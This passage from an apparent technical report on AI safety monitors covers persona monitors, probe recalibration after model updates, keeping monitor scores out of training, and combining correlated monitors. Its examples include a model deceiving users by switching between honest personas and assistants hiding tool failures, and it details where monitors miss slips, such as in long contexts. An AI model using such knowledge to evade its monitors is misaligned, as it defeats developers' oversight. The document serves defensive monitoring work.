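Persona monitors are most useful if a model's aims belong to the character it is playing. Marks and colleagues aren't sure that a model's aims always do. They imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics.

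The model might learn to play a character, Alice, who lies. It might instead play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, a character who doesn't know the answer, when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies in the second case, but the system still deceives the user through the rule that chooses between them. If both characters are polite and helpful, a persona monitor could find nothing wrong with either.

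Personas probably account for most of a chat model's goal-directed behaviour. Pre-training teaches the model to represent people pursuing goals, and reusing that ability is probably easier than learning a new source of goals during post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Outside a conversation, chat models also rarely show coherent goals and mostly continue documents as base models do.

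However, reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any persona, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human games. More post-training gives language models more opportunity to develop such behaviour. The evidence that models reuse features from pre-training may also be biased, because those features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

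Existing evidence doesn't settle whether a normal persona score predicts what a model will do, so the score is better evidence of how the model is speaking. A rule that an agent can't deploy anything without approval through a separate button works whether or not the score predicts the agent's actions.

### Recalibrating after a change

An activation monitor depends on the particular model it was built for. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small chat models to recognise things such as harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models and ran the old probes on them. Storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. New probes recovered most of the loss, so the information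 was usually still there but along a different direction.

A probe's threshold can also stop working even though its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of probes that detect harmful prompts so that they flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the underlying models with updated versions. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

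This can happen because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and the probe flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

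In the nine comparisons from the first phase of their study, Shire and Kim brought the false positive rate back to about 1% by rescoring harmless prompts and resetting the threshold. A slip monitor takes more work to reset because it reads replies, so the updated model has to answer the stored messages again. The developer also has to produce new examples of slips, because resetting the threshold restores the false positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate.

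Duan repaired probes by mapping the updated model's activations back onto the old model's, which required no labels and worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried mappings of this kind, the false positive rate often remained far from its target, so the threshold still needs to be checked afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several models into a shared form, where a single probe worked about as well as a separate one for each model. Its test data contained equal numbers of each class, so the results are weak evidence of how well an alarm for rare slips would work.

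A model's private reasoning needs a separate baseline. Marks and colleagues don't know whether models treat this reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps produce what the Assistant says. Turning reasoning off may not restore the old baseline. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) studied models with both modes and found that post-training of the non-reasoning mode moved its activations towards those of exploratory reasoning.

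Monitors can miss a short slip in a long context. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, an attention probe missed most cyberattack requests in long contexts but only 10% of short ones. The long contexts were large blocks of code with the request at the beginning, near the end or at the very end. A developer could test a monitor by placing known slips at the same positions, and should set its threshold using normal conversations as long as the ones it will monitor.

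Agent tools introduce situations that don't occur in ordinary chats. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces the MOOD benchmark, whose training data leave out seven kinds of failure and include only successful tool calls. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a safety classifier caught 91% of familiar unsafe ones, but only 0.6% of conversations in which the assistant hid a tool's failure or pretended that a missing tool existed. The calibration data for an agent should therefore include failed commands, missing tools and long tool outputs, and the monitor may need retraining as well as a new threshold.

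### Keeping monitors independent

Adversaries can weaken a monitor, and so can training that rewards low scores from the monitor. Kramár and colleagues regard attackers who adapt to a defence as an unsolved problem.

The safest policy is to keep a monitor's scores out of training, even indirectly, such as when choosing the version of a model that raises the fewest alarms. That version might slip less often, or the monitor might be worse at detecting its slips, and developers can't tell which from the monitor's scores. They can still train models not to slip by using examples that people have found and labelled without using the monitor.

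A developer can also hold some monitors back for occasional audits. If alarms from the everyday monitor fall by 80% after a training run and alarms from the held-back monitors fall by a similar amount, slips have probably become rarer. If only the everyday monitor's alarms fall, that monitor may have stopped working. The held-back monitors lose their value if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes them. The stored conversations used to set the thresholds also need protection from tampering.

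### When two monitors are better than one

Suppose two monitors each miss 30% of slips, and the system raises an alarm if either one does. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of slips. If they always miss the same slips, the second monitor adds nothing. In general, when each monitor misses a share m and their misses have a correlation ρ,

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

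With a correlation of 0.2, both miss 13% of slips, and with 0.8 they miss 26%.

The second monitor also brings its own false alarms. If each monitor flags 1% of normal conversations, together they could flag nearly 2%. To keep the total at 1%, the developer might tighten both thresholds so that each monitor now misses 35% of slips. With a correlation of 0.2, both miss

0.35² + 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 17%,

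which is still much better than one monitor. With a correlation of 0.8, they miss 30%, the same as a single monitor, at twice the work. (If the false alarms overlap too, the thresholds need less tightening, but the gain is still small.)

The MOOD tests by Feng and colleagues show the same pattern. The researchers combined a safety classifier with two anomaly detectors. One measures perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to a model trained on safe conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between the activations and those of safe conversations, which accounts for how much safe activations normally vary in each direction. The combined versions add the scores instead of raising an alarm when any one monitor does.

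| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Extreme flattery caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 38.8% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| Five similar classifiers | 37.1% | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Classifier and perplexity | 43.1% | 58.6% | 10.9% |
| Classifier and activation distance | 44.8% | 53.8% | 98.4% |
| Classifier and both detectors | 45.7% | 59.9% | 97.8% |

Five similar classifiers did slightly worse than one because their scores were highly correlated. The unusualness detectors helped, but one of them, activation distance, flagged almost every Swahili conversation. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to that detector's data cut its combined false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left the average detection rate at 44.8%.

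Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit in detecting jailbreaks. A probe and a text classifier worked much better together than either did alone, while combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

Two projections from the same layer would probably be a poor pair of monitors for detecting slips. A role probe and a text classifier might also be a poor pair, since both respond to style and could miss an invented user message that sounds like the Assistant. A record of which tokens the model generated would catch that message whatever its style. Unusualness detectors are attractive for base-model-like generation because they don't need examples of slips, although perplexity could miss predictable text such as a memorised licence. The monitors should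 run in parallel, because the judge in a cascade never receives the slips that the first stage passes as normal.

A developer has to measure the correlation between two monitors' misses on slips that weren't used to build either monitor, because both may do well on the ones that were. Training on more kinds of failure doesn't remove the need for this test. When Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on six of their seven kinds of failure and tested it on the seventh, the extra variety clearly helped with some kinds, such as hidden tool use, but made little difference to most. A developer should therefore leave at least one kind of slip out of training entirely and keep adding newly recorded slips to the test.
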